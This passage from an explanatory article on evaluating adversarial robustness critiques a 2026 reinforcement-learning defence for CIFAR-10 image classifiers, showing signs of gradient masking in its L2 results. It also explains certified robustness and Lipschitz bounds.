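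Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary network of the same architecture, or a similar one for the roughly half that had no exact match. The robust networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### A worked case: training by reinforcement learning

In June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* proposed a defence in which the network learns from rewards. During training, the network samples a label from its predicted probabilities and receives a reward if the label is right. Half of the time, the training program picks a label uniformly at random instead. The researchers report that this makes the gradients smaller and their directions less stable.

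The paper's main result is for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network attacked by L2 PGD with a budget of 7.0 and 250 steps. Accuracy under attack was 5.00% with ordinary training and 55.77% with reinforcement learning, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.74% to 88.50%. The table applies the six checks to the new network.

| Check | Reported? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero gradients | No, only average gradient sizes | Smaller than with ordinary training |
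| Loss at every step | No, only the gradient's size and direction | Successive gradients often pointed in partly opposite directions |
| Larger budgets | Yes, L2 budgets up to 7.0 | Accuracy fell slowly, from 71.17% at 0.5 to 55.77% at 7.0 |
| Many steps against one | No | None |
| Gradient-free attacks and transferred images | Yes | Transferred images left 8.29% |
| Other attacks and losses | Yes | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 16.71%, against 15.42% for ordinary training |

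The transfer result alone is enough to reject the 55.77% figure, because adversarial images computed on the ordinary network fooled the new one far more often than a direct attack did at the same L2 budget.

The researchers' own L-infinity results give a second proof. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by at most 8/255 gives a total L2 change of at most 1.74. Every image within that L-infinity budget is therefore also within an L2 budget of 2.0, and an L2 attack with that budget should succeed at least as often as the L-infinity attack.

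| L2 budget | Accuracy under L2 PGD | L-infinity budget that fits inside it | Accuracy under L-infinity PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.11% | 4/255 | 49.28% |
| 2.0 | 69.05% | 8/255 | 15.76% |
| 3.5 | 65.52% | 16/255 | 4.18% |

The L2 attack leaves 65.52% accuracy at a budget of 3.5, but the true robust accuracy is at most 4.18%, because the images misclassified under the sign attack are also within that budget. The researchers say that taking the sign removes the gradient information that their training disrupts. This may explain why the L2 attack fails, but it doesn't change the 4.18% bound.

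Tiny gradients are another possible cause. Attack software often sets a minimum for the gradient length it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. A gradient below that minimum produces a shortened L2 step, while the sign step keeps its full size. Counting very small and zero gradients would help test this.

The L2 attack also seems too weak on some ordinary networks. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at the budget of 7.0. The researchers attribute this to its architecture, but a failed attack is more likely, because the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 distance of only 0.33, about a twentieth of that budget, to reach random target classes on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

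The researchers ran the most revealing checks, and they say their training hides adversarial images without removing them. They recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combined network kept 38.49% accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 8/255, compared with 25.08% for adversarial training alone, and it also did better under AutoAttack and on transferred images.

This improvement is more credible, but reinforcement learning may not be its only cause. The networks trained by reinforcement learning had 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the others. The combined network still shows signs of masking in L2, where transferred images reduced its accuracy to 22.56% and the direct attack reduced it only to 48.63%. An attack designed for this defence might lower its other accuracy figures too.

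### What a certificate adds

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates provide a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no change within the budget can alter the predicted label, so they also cover attacks not yet invented.

Croce and Hein give an example in which the two bounds almost meet. One MNIST network has a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, so only about 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. Comparing the two methods can also reveal mistakes, because if an attack within the budget fools the network on a certified image, the proof or the code contains an error.

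Many certificates rely on a bound on how much a network can amplify a change to its input. Suppose a change of size d to the image moves the network's internal features by at most L · d, and the final classifier keeps its label as long as the features move by no more than r. Then no change smaller than r/L can alter the label. With r = 0.6 and L = 3, the certified distance is 0.2.

It is hard to find a value of L that is both provable and small. Computing the smallest valid L is intractable in general, even for a two-layer network, and a loose estimate gives a certified distance too short to be useful. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

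A limit known to hold only at tested points is not a certificate. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* encourages a small Lipschitz constant L by adding random noise to the training images and penalising the network when its features move too far. Its MNIST network kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the networks without the penalty almost entirely failed. But the features could move further at points between the noise samples, so the researchers describe this robustness as empirical, and 52.9% is only an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under attack at that budget.
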